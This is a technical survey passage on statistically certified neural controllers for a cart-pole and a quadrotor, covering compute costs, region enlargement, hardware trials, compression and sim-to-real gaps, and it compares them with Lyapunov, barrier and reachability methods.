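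The times in the last column are rough. Fujimoto and colleagues plot run times for a million steps on HalfCheetah, which isn't in the table, but their final scores come from five million steps, so the hours for the four robots are probably scaled-up estimates. Curcio and colleagues had no published times for the speed-limit tasks and assumed similar ones. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) supports that assumption, reporting 4.8 to 6.6 hours per million steps for six safe-learning methods on the Ant and Walker2d versions, although none of the six is among the eight baselines.

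The follow-up papers allow a comparison in processor cores alone, which avoids converting between core-hours and graphics-card hours. Curcio and colleagues trained Curr-ES for 2.46 hours on the cart and 14.33 hours on the quadrotor, with up to 1,000 cores. Training the baselines for a million steps took about 4 hours on the cart and 10 hours on the quadrotor, on one core. Curr-ES therefore used up to about 600 times as much core time for the cart and 1,400 times as much for the quadrotor. The difference in computation is somewhat smaller than these ratios because the baselines' single core was a much faster model. Part of the extra computation is used to enlarge the operating region, which the baselines do not attempt.

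No one has compared the methods using equal computing time. In the time one SMC-ES run takes, an engineer could train hundreds of reinforcement-learning policies, test them all with $\delta$ suitably divided among the tests, and keep the best one that passes. This would very likely work on Hopper, where four of seven ready-made policies passed. It might not work on Humanoid, where none of four passed, and SMC-ES would then have a clearer advantage.

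### Why eight times the cores gave four times the speed

Curcio and colleagues measured how the training time for HalfCheetah with a speed limit depends on the number of cores. They chose this task because its simulations are quick, so any time lost between simulations is easy to see.

| Cores | Hours | Speed-up | Ideal speed-up | Core-hours used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4.05 | 1.0 | 1 | 518 |
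| 256 | 2.41 | 1.7 | 2 | 617 |
| 512 | 1.36 | 3.0 | 4 | 696 |
| 1,024 | 1.02 | 4.0 | 8 | 1,044 |

The last doubling of the number of cores shortened training by 20 minutes but used 50% more core-hours. The four training times fit fairly well to a model in which about 35 minutes of the work cannot be parallelized and the rest divides evenly among the cores. If that model holds, adding more cores cannot reduce training time below about 35 minutes.

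Curcio and colleagues attribute the loss to communication. At every iteration, the program sends network weights to the workers, the processes that run the simulations. A network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons and Humanoid's 376 inputs and 17 outputs has about 29,400 weights, or 118 kilobytes at four bytes each. Sending one set to each of 1,000 workers moves 118 megabytes per iteration before any of them can start.

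Salimans and colleagues had solved this problem with shared random seeds. All workers start with the same weights $\theta$ and the same list of seeds, one for each perturbation. Each worker generates its own $\zeta_i$ from its seed, simulates the two variants, and sends back only their scores instead of the weights. After receiving all the scores, each worker regenerates all the perturbations from their seeds, computes the direction $g$ and makes the same update. With 100 pairs and 29,400 weights, each worker generates about three million random numbers per iteration, which takes a small fraction of a second.

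SMC-ES does not use this method, but Curr-ES and the study of very small networks both do. Cao and colleagues report training times of roughly one to four hours for the cart and sometimes more than ten hours for the quadrotor, on up to 1,000 cores. Neither group repeated the scaling test, so the gain is unknown.

Shared seeds may not recover all of the lost time, because the search can also have too few runs to fill the available cores. Once a policy is safe on every training scenario, usually only one scenario is Pareto-worst, so an iteration with 200 variants consists of 200 runs and would leave most of 1,024 cores idle. Using more variants would occupy those cores and give a better estimate of the direction, but the number of iterations would not fall in proportion.

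### Verification calls and replication

Curcio and colleagues mark the number of verification calls at the end of each training curve. The speed-limit tasks needed fewer calls than the standard ones, which the researchers attribute to the wider range of behaviour a policy can show when its speed is not limited. Noise increased search iterations but reduced verification calls, presumably because a policy trained with random errors already copes with many scenarios outside its training set. Making fewer calls also reduces the chance that a bad policy passes by luck.

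Independent checks will have to wait for the code, which Curcio and colleagues promise to publish when a journal or conference accepts the paper, together with the trained policies, the logs and all the settings. With the policies, another group could test the Humanoid controller on new scenarios using a tiny fraction of the computation that training required. Repeating the training from several random seeds would take a computing cluster. No independent replication appears to have been published by early December 2026, and Riccardo Curcio, the first author of SMC-ES, is also an author of both follow-up studies.

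## Operating regions and tests on hardware

A certificate covers only the initial states from which the tester draws scenarios. In the robot benchmarks, these states were small variations of one upright pose. A controller for a real machine should recover from a wide range of states, and its user needs to know that range. Curr-ES, Curcio and colleagues' extension of SMC-ES, searches for a policy and the range of initial states it can handle together.

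### An ellipsoid from a linear model

The region from which Curr-ES starts should contain only states from which some controller can succeed, because a single hopeless scenario can block the search. Curcio and colleagues find such a region with a linear model of the machine:

$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the state changes by itself, and $B$ describes the effect of the action. For the pole, a linear model replaces the sine of the angle with the angle itself. This approximation is accurate near upright but 12% too large at the limit of 0.8 radians. A linear controller $a_t = F s_t$ sets the action in proportion to the state, so the closed loop becomes $s_{t+1} = (A+BF)s_t$.

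The safety proof for this loop uses a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target that shrinks at every step. In an invented example, a machine's state is a single number with $s_{t+1} = 1.2\,s_t + a_t$. Without control, the state drifts away from zero. With $a_t = -0.4\,s_t$, the next state is $0.8\,s_t$. The function $V(s) = s^2/0.09$ equals 1 at $s = \pm 0.3$ and falls to 64% of its value at each step. Any run that starts between −0.3 and 0.3 therefore stays there, approaches zero, and never reaches a safety limit of 0.35.

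When the state has several numbers, some of them may need to grow for a while. The cart, for instance, has to move away from the centre to get under a leaning pole. The function $V(s) = s^\top P s$ therefore combines all the numbers, and the condition on it is

$$(A+BF)^\top P\,(A+BF) - P \prec 0$$

$V$ therefore falls at every step from every state except zero. The states with $s^\top P s \le 1$ form an ellipsoid, and no run of the linear model that starts inside it can leave. Convex optimisation finds $F$ and $P$ together, with extra constraints that keep the ellipsoid within the safety limits and the force within the motor's range.

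The proof is about the linear controller, so the neural policy still has to pass the statistical test on this region.

### Stretching one axis at a time

The ellipsoid has one principal axis for each dimension of the state. The half-length of axis $i$ is $1/\sqrt{e_i}$, where $e_i$ is the corresponding eigenvalue of $P$. An axis usually combines several state variables. For example, one might run from "right of centre and leaning left" to "left of centre and leaning right".

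Once a policy passes on the first region, Curr-ES repeats these steps:

1. Lengthen one axis, by an amount that depends on a fixed step size and the room left for expansion.
2. Retrain the policy for the larger region with the solve-and-verify loop of SMC-ES.
3. If a policy passes, keep it with its region and reward bound, and go on to the next axis.
4. If none passes, return to the last verified policy and region, and lock that axis for good.

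The procedure ends when every axis is locked. It is a greedy search, so it may miss the largest possible region. An axis that locks early stays locked even if later training on the other axes would have made the policy good enough to extend it. The step size matters too, because a failed attempt to add 20% locks an axis that could have grown by 10%. Smaller steps avoid this but take more rounds. (They also mean more tests, which weakens the stated confidence unless a fresh test follows at the end.)

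### What 6 times and 224 times mean

Curcio and colleagues report final regions 6.14 times as large as the starting ellipsoid for the cart and 224.04 times as large for the quadrotor. The quadrotor result looks far more impressive. But if these are volume ratios, which fits the stated aim of maximising the region's volume, the two results are almost the same. The cart's state has 4 numbers and the quadrotor's has 12, so the average growth per axis is

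$$6.14^{1/4} \approx 1.57 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 224.04^{1/12} \approx 1.57$$

Doubling every axis would multiply the volume by 16 for the cart and by 4,096 for the quadrotor.

The growth also depends on how cautious the starting ellipsoid was. In their later study of very small networks, Cao and colleagues measured each policy's growth as a percentage of the maximum the limits allow. On the cart, the averages were between 95% and 98%, so a better search could not have raised the cart's figure much.

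Curcio and colleagues ran the safety part of the test on four controllers trained with soft actor-critic (SAC). All four had trained with randomised physical parameters. This table gives their violation probabilities:

| Training method | Cart, original region | Cart, enlarged | Quadrotor, original region | Quadrotor, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 13.66% | 20.20% | 8.58% | 18.69% |
| SAC, Lyapunov function in the reward | 2.57% | 7.20% | 5.26% | 14.95% |
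| SAC, penalty for violations | 2.55% | 7.06% | 47.62% | 54.05% |
| SAC, added to the linear controller | 4.97% | 8.35% | 14.60% | 40.65% |
| Curr-ES, with or without training noise | none found | none found | none found | none found |

The test was harder for the Curr-ES policies because they also had to reach their promised reward. But they had been trained on the enlarged region step by step and the SAC policies had not, which makes the comparison on that region less fair. On the original region, even the best SAC policy had 2.5 times the permitted violation probability.

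### Where the test scenarios fall

Curr-ES draws initial states uniformly from the ellipsoid. In 12 dimensions, almost all of the volume lies near the surface, so the test rarely starts near the centre. It also rarely starts far out along any single axis, because a state that is extreme in one direction leaves little room in the other eleven. The shares follow from the geometry of the ellipsoid:

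| Share of initial states that lie | Cart | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| less than halfway from the centre to the surface | 6.3% | 0.02% |
| inside the original region | 16% | 0.45% |
| more than 80% of the way out along a given axis | 3.1% | 0.03% |

A quadrotor policy could therefore fail from every state in the original region and still satisfy the 1% limit. A test of 1,000 runs would very probably detect that flaw, since about four or five runs would start in the original region. If the flaw affected only starts in the inner half of the enlarged region, the test would miss it 78% of the time.

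These figures understate how much the centre is tested. The centre is the target, so a run that starts near the surface and ends in a stable hover passes through states close to it. States far out on one axis don't get this indirect testing. For example, a hovering drone whose goal jumps two metres away has a large position error and everything else near zero. This is an everyday task, but a test of 1,000 runs would probably include no starts like it.

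Another 459 runs without a failure, either from the original region or from hovering drones with new goals, would certify the policy for the case tested. Curcio and colleagues report no failures from the original region, which helps if those results come from the final policy.

### Trials on the cart

For the hardware trials, Curcio and colleagues compared the linear controller with two Curr-ES policies. One had trained without noise and the other with random sensor and motor errors. They started the physical cart at three distances from its target and let each run last 20 seconds. They then repeated the trials with a high-power fan blowing. The table gives the time until the cart settled and its average position error:

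| Start | Fan | Linear controller | Curr-ES, no training noise | Curr-ES, training noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | off | 19.1 s, 10 mm | 15.4 s, 8 mm | 1.2 s, 4 mm |
| 0.20 m | off | 20.0 s, 23 mm | 14.0 s, 8 mm | 1.4 s, 5 mm |
| 0.28 m | off | 19.3 s, 8 mm | 18.8 s, 8 mm | 1.7 s, 3 mm |
| 0.10 m | on | 18.4 s, 43 mm | 18.2 s, 28 mm | 1.4 s, 31 mm |
| 0.20 m | on | 19.4 s, 45 mm | 19.0 s, 30 mm | 1.7 s, 27 mm |
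| 0.28 m | on | 2.4 s, 12 mm | 20.0 s, 28 mm | 1.2 s, 3 mm |

The policy trained with noise settled within two seconds in every case. The noise-free policy was usually slightly better than the linear controller, but in the last row it was clearly worse on both measures. Settling times probably exaggerate the differences, because a cart that takes almost 19 seconds to settle but has an average error of 8 mm is more likely to be oscillating around the threshold than to be out of control.

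The fan results are also erratic. With the fan on, the noise-trained policy's error was 31 mm from the nearest start and 3 mm from the farthest. Curcio and colleagues attribute such irregularities to the changing force of the wind. If so, conditions varied between trials about as much as the controllers did, and separating the two effects would require many repetitions. They do not report how many repetitions they ran on the cart. If each condition was a single run, six successes in a row would show, with 99% confidence, only that the failure probability is below 54%, assuming random starts.

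The certificate does not cover the fan trials, because the simulated errors are independent from step to step and average to zero, whereas a fan pushes mostly in one direction. Success in the wind is evidence that the controller is also robust to disturbances the test did not cover.

### Trials on the quadrotor

The quadrotor flew a sequence of waypoints in an indoor cage of 4 by 4 by 2.5 metres, and each new waypoint appeared when the drone reached the previous one. Before the flights, Curcio and colleagues ran each controller three times in Gazebo, a robot simulator, with a detailed model from the drone's manufacturer. All three controllers did about equally well in simulation.

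On the real drone, the policy trained with noise flew most smoothly and had the lowest tracking error, with and without the fan. The policy trained without noise finished faster but flew more aggressively and less accurately. The linear controller was slow in still air and failed in the wind, which Curcio and colleagues attribute mainly to the mismatch between its model and the drone.

The final policies passed every hardware trial that Curcio and colleagues report. Policies from the first stage of Curr-ES did much worse. All four had passed the same statistical test, with $\varepsilon=\delta=1\%$, on the original, smaller region, but three failed outside the simulator used for that test. On the cart, the first-stage policy trained without noise failed to stabilise the pole, while the one trained with noise succeeded but was less stable than its final version. On the quadrotor, neither first-stage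 policy completed the course in Gazebo. The one trained with noise tracked the course well at first, then crashed.

Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large verified region is essential for moving a policy to a real machine, and that its size can serve as a measure of readiness. The experiment cannot establish this, because the final policies had also trained for longer and on more varied states. Training a policy for just as long on the small region would separate these effects. The quadrotor may also have failed simply because a new waypoint put it outside the small region, so the certificate did not apply to that flight.

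### Very small networks

In October 2026, Cao and colleagues used Curr-ES to find out how small a verified controller can be. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 neurons each, for both machines, at 50 and 100 control steps per second. The quadrotor networks range from 44 to 1,604 weights.

They also tried a residual design, in which the network's output is added to the command of a fixed linear controller:

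$$a_t = \pi_\theta(s_t) + F s_t$$

The linear controller handles most of the task from the beginning, so the network only has to learn a correction. For comparison, they trained both designs with the violation-penalised form of soft actor-critic. The table shows how many of the five sizes passed the test:

| Machine and rate | Evolution strategy | Evolution strategy, residual | Soft actor-critic | Soft actor-critic, residual |
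|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart, 50 Hz | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Cart, 100 Hz | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Quadrotor, 50 Hz | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Quadrotor, 100 Hz | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The evolution strategy failed three times, with 2 neurons per layer at both rates and with 4 at 50 Hz. But among the verified quadrotor policies, larger networks tended to have smaller operating regions. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of estimating a search direction when there are many weights. For a linear score and 100 pairs of variants, the error formula gives a squared error of 0.45 times the signal with 44 weights and 16 times the signal with 1,604.

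All of these networks fit easily on a cheap chip. Cao and colleagues converted them to C code and measured them on a 128 MHz microcontroller:

| Measure | Smallest value | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent memory | 0.5 kB | 7.5 kB |
| Working memory | 40 bytes | 304 bytes |
| Time per decision | 10 µs | 259 µs |
| Energy per decision | 0.25 µJ | 3.67 µJ |

At 100 decisions per second, even the slowest network occupies the chip only 2.6% of the time. The duration of a decision varied by less than 25 nanoseconds, which makes it easy to schedule other work on the same chip. These figures are from bench measurements; in the physical trials, a Raspberry Pi controlled the cart, and the quadrotor used its own flight controller.

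### Verified policies that crashed

Cao and colleagues then tested the best verified policy from each method on the physical machines, weighting reward bound and region size equally in the selection. On the cart, the plain evolution-strategy policies stabilised the pole at both control rates. With the residual policies, the system swayed slightly at 50 Hz and kept oscillating at 100 Hz. The quadrotor completed the waypoint course with the plain policies but crashed at both rates with the residual ones.

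These crashes are the most important hardware result in this line of work. They show that the size of the verified region was not a reliable sign of readiness for hardware in these tests. In simulation, the residual design had looked better than the plain design by almost every measure. It passed the test at every size, and its quadrotor regions were larger on average. It also did better in Gazebo with the manufacturer's model, so a more detailed simulator did not reveal the problem either.

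The crashes almost certainly happened because the real drone behaved differently from the simulated one or because the course contained situations that were rare in the test, rather than as the occasional failures the certificate allows. If a 1% limit had held on the real drone and each policy had made one flight, the chance of both crashing would have been at most one in 10,000. Even with ten flights each, the chance of both crashing at least once would have been below 1%.

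Cao and colleagues blame the fixed linear controller because it relies on an inaccurate model and cannot adapt. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, since a linear controller of the same kind had flown the real drone in still air in the earlier trials, though slowly. The network had learned to correct that controller's behaviour in the simulator, and the same corrections may have been wrong on the real drone. Adding noise during training does little to prevent this, because the policy learns to tolerate errors that average out, while the errors from a wrong model stay in the same direction.

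### A changed network needs a new test

A certificate holds only for the simulator, scenario distribution and exact network used in the test, so compressing the network afterwards voids the certificate. The usual compression methods are pruning, which removes neurons or connections, and quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits.

In *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) compressed a simulated driving policy with 73,986 weights that could handle five tasks, such as following a lane or stopping at a line and then driving on. Pruning it to 6,210 weights made it fail all five. Training the pruned network to imitate the original restored all five abilities, provided that the training examples covered every task. Storing the restored network's weights as 8-bit integers then made it fail some of the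 tasks that require stopping and restarting, while 16-bit floating-point numbers did no harm. The unpruned network could still do all five tasks with 8-bit weights.

Irfan and colleagues also found that a compressed network could drive worse than the original even when its commands stayed very close to the original's. In a closed loop, a small error changes the next observation, and the errors can build up. Comparing the two networks' outputs on recorded data therefore cannot replace a new test.

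*Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (Li, Leong and Chaffey, 2026) gives a check for whether quantisation is safe for a special class of networks, whose output is the solution of an equation. If quantisation changes the weights by less than a safety margin, the equation still has exactly one solution and the network can still compute it. In tests on handwritten digits, networks quantised after training worked with five or more bits per weight and failed with three or four. Networks trained with quantisation also worked with four bits. The check guarantees that the quantised network's output is close to the original's, but a drone controller would also need a proof that the small difference cannot cause a crash.

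Even without compression, another processor may round a network's calculations differently. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour. Every exact verification tool they tested could be fooled this way. An ordinary policy is unlikely to contain such a trap, but the result shows that even a mathematical proof about a network may not hold for the network as it runs on the hardware.

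Statistical testing has an advantage here because the tester can run the final code on the final chip and simulate only the machine it controls. The slowest of the small networks would need a little over four minutes on the chip to make the decisions for 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps. Cao and colleagues plan to include quantisation in the search, so that the network they test already has its final precision.

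### Allowing for a difference between simulator and reality

A new test cannot repair a wrong simulator, but a stricter requirement can allow for some error. The simplest version uses the total variation distance $d$ between simulated and real runs, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any event. A violation is one such event, so

$$p_{\text{real}} \le p_{\text{sim}} + d$$

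Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, use this idea for a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables. They compute a tube around its predicted path that contains at least 95% of flights. The guarantee falls to 80% if the distance is at most 0.15, and to 70% if it is at most 0.25. They increased the simulator's noise to stand in for reality. The error bound behind the tube then held in 88.6% and 80.5% of flights, respectively, so both guarantees held. When they aimed for the same 80% and 70% guarantees but ignored the shift, the bound held in only 70.9% and 49.6% of flights.

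A distance of $d = 0.15$ raises a certificate's limit from $\varepsilon = 1\%$ to 16%, and no simulated test can establish a real limit of 1% unless $d$ is below 0.01. Distances in published examples are much larger. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), for example, estimates one at about 0.129.

The user also has to know $d$. Hashemi and colleagues estimated it from 300,000 trajectories, which are easy to generate in a simulator. On a real drone, 300,000 flights of five seconds would take 17 days in the air. If the simulator contains no noise, the distance between whole paths is useless. With a slight error in friction, practically no real path exactly matches a simulated one, so $d$ is 1, its maximum. Comparing only the outcomes, success or violation, avoids this problem. But the distance is then the difference between the real and simulated violation probabilities,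 and measuring it would already reveal the real probability.

### Measuring the simulator's error

Another approach is to measure the simulator's error on the real robot and include it in the simulation. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, did this for small wheeled robots and a four-legged one. They put the real robot in randomly chosen states, gave it random commands, and recorded the largest difference $\Lambda$ between its movement over one short step and the model's prediction. Then they tested the controller in a simulator that adds a random error of up to $\Lambda$ at each step. The controllers that passed also worked on the robots without further tuning.

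The number of hardware measurements follows from the zero-failure formula. If none of 459 independent measurements exceeds $\Lambda$, then with 99% confidence at most 1% of further ones will. The measurements can be short, and the robot does not have to risk a crash.

One weakness is that the 1% applies to each step. At that rate, an error larger than $\Lambda$ is almost certain to occur at some point in 1,000 steps. If the risks are simply added up, keeping the chance below 1% for the whole run would require a limit of 0.001% per step and about 460,000 measurements. Using random errors also makes the test too easy. Without correction by the controller, 100 errors in random directions would typically add up to about ten times a single error, while 100 in the same direction would add up to a hundred times. A model with the wrong friction or motor strength produces errors in the same direction.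 A stronger test would search for the most harmful sequence of errors no larger than $\Lambda$.

The simulator's error may also depend on what the machine is doing, for instance if it is larger at high speed. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) therefore estimates the error as a function of state and action. The method requires limits on how fast the error can change between neighbouring states and on the variance of the noise, as well as samples that cover the entire state space. Such coverage is realistic for a wheeled robot with three state variables but not for a quadrotor with 12. The paper also compares a simple model with a detailed simulator, so it is still an assumption that the results carry over to the real machine.

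Simulated runs show why randomness matters. An earlier method treated the detailed simulator as deterministic, and its controller collided with obstacles in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting state.

Engineers often use a simpler safety margin. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026), a drone policy was moved from its training simulator to another simulator, Gazebo. Its deepest intrusion into an obstacle's safety zone, averaged over 100 flights, rose from 0.1 to 18.8 mm. The worst intrusion was 97.1 mm, so the paper proposes treating obstacles as larger during training. In a real flight past 12 goals, the worst intrusion was 8 cm, which a margin of 97.1 mm would have covered. But if the 100 flights were a random sample, they show only that, with 99% confidence, at most 4.5% of flights in Gazebo would exceed 97.1 mm.

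### Testing the real machine

Running the statistical test on the machine itself avoids the simulator. The arithmetic is the same as before, but the samples are usually far too small. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calculates that 20 successes in 20 trials give a lower limit of 83.2% on the success rate at 95% confidence, so the real failure rate could be almost 17%.

A proper hardware test is feasible for the cart. Establishing a 1% limit on the failure rate with 99% confidence would take 459 runs without a failure, or about two and a half hours at 20 seconds each, plus the time to reset the cart. The resets are the difficult part. Cao and colleagues consider it impractical to put a physical machine into every possible starting state, since someone would have to release the pole at a chosen angle while both cart and pole move at chosen speeds. The tester could instead choose a distribution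 that the hardware can produce, such as random cart positions with the pole at rest, or random new goals for a hovering drone. The certificate would then apply to the real machine, though in fewer situations.

The runs must also be independent, which is harder to arrange on hardware than in a simulator. *Physical AI* points out that trials can share a setup or an operator. If all 459 runs use one cart on one afternoon, they give little evidence of how the controller would handle a worn belt or a different cart. With a drone, each failure may also require a repair, which changes the drone slightly for later runs.

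Simulation can sometimes reduce the number of real trials. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a policy in many simulated scenarios and repeat a few of them on the real robot. They correct the simulated average by the average difference in those pairs:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,(Y_i - f_i)$$

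Here $f$ is a simulated result, $Y$ a real one, $n$ the number of pairs and $N$ the number of additional simulations. The confidence interval for the real average is valid even if the simulator is wrong. For robot arms that handle objects, this method reduced the number of hardware trials needed by 20% to 25%.

The saving disappears for a policy that has already passed in simulation. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) notes that pairing saves nothing when simulated and real results are uncorrelated. A verified policy succeeds in nearly every simulated run, so $f$ is almost always 1 and cannot predict which real runs will fail. The differences $Y_i - f_i$ then vary as much as the real results do, and the tester needs as many real trials as without a simulator.

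Graded results contain more information than success or failure because they distinguish a pole that nearly fails, swinging to 0.75 radians, from one that stays within 0.1. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) introduces a test that compares two policies on such scores and can stop as soon as the difference is clear. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a test of this kind needed 18 trials to establish a difference that took 80 with yes-or-no results. It would suit the fan trials, which compared how well controllers coped. Establishing an upper limit on the probability of a rare crash is harder, because even a hundred comfortable runs reveal little about that probability unless the tester can justify an assumption about how the scores are distributed.

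## How this guarantee differs from other guarantees for neural controllers

A certificate from SMC-ES or Curr-ES bounds how often the cart drops its pole, but guarantees nothing about any particular starting state. Other methods can give stronger or more detailed guarantees, but they usually require more knowledge of the system or a much smaller problem.

### Lyapunov and barrier certificates

The Lyapunov proof behind the starting region of Curr-ES covers only a linear controller on a linear model. The same idea works for a neural policy and the cart's full equations. Researchers train a second network to serve as the Lyapunov function $V$, the measure of distance from the target, and then prove that

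$$V(g(s)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(s)$$

for every state $s$ in a box with $V(s) < \rho$. Here $g(s)$ is the next state under the policy, which must also lie in the box, and $\kappa$ is a small positive number. A run that starts in this region therefore never leaves it and approaches the target. If the region lies within the safety limits, the run is safe forever, so the guarantee needs no horizon, $\varepsilon$ or $\delta$. It does not include a minimum reward.

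Curcio and colleagues object that building a certificate of this kind usually requires manual work and explicit knowledge of the machine. The first objection is partly out of date, because training now produces $V$ automatically.

The proof still has to cover infinitely many states. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how one leading verifier does this. It encloses each operation in the formula between two linear functions, which gives a guaranteed bound for a whole box of states. If the bound is too loose, it splits the box in two and tries again, processing tens of thousands of boxes in parallel. Splitting helps because a short piece of a curve is nearly straight. For pole angles from 0 to 0.8 radians, a straight line between the ends of the sine curve is off by up to 0.03. With two lines, each covering half the range,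 the largest error is about 0.01.

The number of boxes can grow very quickly with the dimension. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) verified policies for several machines with two state variables in under four seconds each. Verification took 21 hours for the cart and pole, which has four state variables. For a quadrotor restricted to a vertical plane, which has six, they proved in 58 hours that runs never leave a certain region, but did not prove that the runs approach the target.

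For the full quadrotor, with 12 state variables, the group had no proof. Its search still often found states where $V$ failed to shrink, so the group simulated more than a million random runs, all of which reached the target. The group says such sampling gives no formal guarantee. By the zero-failure formula, however, a million independent runs without a failure give a statistical guarantee, with 99% confidence, that the failure probability is at most about 0.0005%. This limit is about 2,000 times stricter than the 1% used in Curr-ES.

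Lyapunov proofs also tend to leave out a small neighbourhood of the target, where the decrease in $V$ is too close to zero to verify. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) leave it out too in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*. They choose network designs that make $V$ positive everywhere except at the target, so only the decrease needs checking. They then enlarge the verified region without retraining the policy, whereas Curr-ES retrains at every stage. Their two test problems, a pendulum and a path-following vehicle, are much smaller than a quadrotor problem.

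The verifier needs the machine's equations, written in operations that it can bound, such as products and sines. The cart's equations can be written this way, but a simulator like MuJoCo, which solves a separate problem for the contact forces at every step, is much harder to express in such operations. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) relaxes the need for known equations by using recorded data, but its example, a magnet that holds an iron ball in the air, has only three state variables.

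Disturbances must also be bounded. Suppose $V$ shrinks by a tenth at every step and a disturbance then adds at most 0.05. A run that starts with $V$ at or below 0.5 stays there, because $0.9\times0.5+0.05=0.5$. This argument does not apply to the noisy version of Curr-ES, because its normally distributed errors are unbounded.

A barrier certificate proves safety without proving that the machine reaches its target. It uses a function $h$ that is zero or positive in the safe region and whose rate of decrease must slow down as it approaches zero:

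$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

The function $h$ should account for the cart's speed as well as its distance to the end of the track. A cart 0.34 metres from the centre and moving outwards at 2 metres per second is still within its 0.35 metre limit but cannot stop in time. If the cart can brake at 10 metres per second squared, a better choice than distance alone for outward motion is $h = 0.35 - x - v^2/20$. At 2 metres per second, the cart needs 0.2 metres to stop, so it must be no more than 0.15 metres from the centre. This formula ignores the pole, and a barrier for the whole task is much harder to find because it must also keep the pole up.

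Evolutionary search can also be combined with proofs. In *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026), a search generates a controller and its certificate, and can return only a pair that passes the check. The tasks include docking under a speed limit and controlling the orientation of a rotating body. The search chooses only the numbers in formulas of a fixed form, a much narrower problem than training a network with thousands of weights.

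### Reachability: following a set of states

Like the SMC-ES certificate, reachability analysis covers a finite horizon, but its guarantee holds for every starting state in a set. From a box of starting states, a program computes a second box that contains every possible next state, then a third box from the second, and so on. If no box contains an unsafe state, every run is safe. If one does, that doesn't prove any run is unsafe, because the boxes also contain states that no run can reach.

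The one-variable machine from the previous section shows how this excess builds up. Its next state is $1.2s + a$, and its controller sets $a = -0.4s$. If the state starts between −0.3 and 0.3, the next state lies between −0.24 and 0.24. A program that bounds the two terms separately gets ±0.36 and ±0.12, which add up to ±0.48 for the next state. After ten steps, its interval has grown to about ±33, while the true states lie within about ±0.03.

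Linear bounds avoid this error because they track how $a$ depends on $s$. They still add some excess for every curved function, and enclosing the result in a simple shape before the next step adds more. Splitting the starting set reduces the excess, but the number of pieces grows with the dimension.

Neural controllers for the cart and pole were an early test of the method, as in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (2017). Standard benchmarks are still small compared with the tasks used for Curr-ES. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) includes a pendulum with two state variables and a network with two layers of 25 neurons. The analysis covers 20 steps of 0.05 seconds, from angles between 1.0 and 1.2 radians and angular velocities between 0 and 0.2. *POLAR-Express* (2023) has tasks of 35 to 150 steps and also includes quadrotors. A Curr-ES run on the physical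 cart is much longer, at 1,000 steps. However, these benchmarks are useful for comparing tools and do not show the limit of what the tools can do.

Reachability analysis handles random disturbances poorly. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* that it classifies an unsafe state as reachable no matter how unlikely the path to it is. The noisy cart would therefore fail the analysis even if it dropped its pole only once in a billion runs.

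### A probability bound for each cell of states

Katz and colleagues keep the probabilities in their analysis of networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. Each network has four continuous inputs: the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, and the time until they are horizontally close. The method divides the input space into cells and uses a neural-network verifier to find all the advice the network could give in each cell. It then treats the cells as the states of a Markov decision process, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

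The collision probability $P(c)$ for cell $c$ comes from repeated use of

$$P(c) = \max_{a\in A_c} \sum_i p_i \max_{c'\in C_i} P(c')$$

where $A_c$ contains the possible pieces of advice, $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$, and $C_i$ contains the cells that this outcome could lead to. Both maxima assume the worst, so the result is an upper bound. In effect, an adversary may move the aircraft to the worst point of its cell at every step. Smaller cells give the adversary less room, as a simplified version with two changing inputs shows:

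| Cells | Computing time | Bound on the collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| 340,000 | 3 minutes | 100% |
| 2.3 million | 9 minutes | 37% |
| 8.9 million | 26 minutes | 3.05% |
| 12 million | 106 minutes | 2.68% |

The full version took about ten days on nine processor cores. For encounters that begin 40 seconds before the aircraft are horizontally close, it gave a bound of 6.05% in the worst cell.

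That bound applies to the worst starting cell, whereas an SMC-ES certificate averages over all starting states. A cart policy that always fails in one small corner could pass the SMC-ES test, but the cell method would give that corner a bound of 100%. The cell method also has no $\delta$, because it uses no random sample. It relies on the assumed probabilities, which here include a 20% chance that the aircraft accelerates against most kinds of advice.

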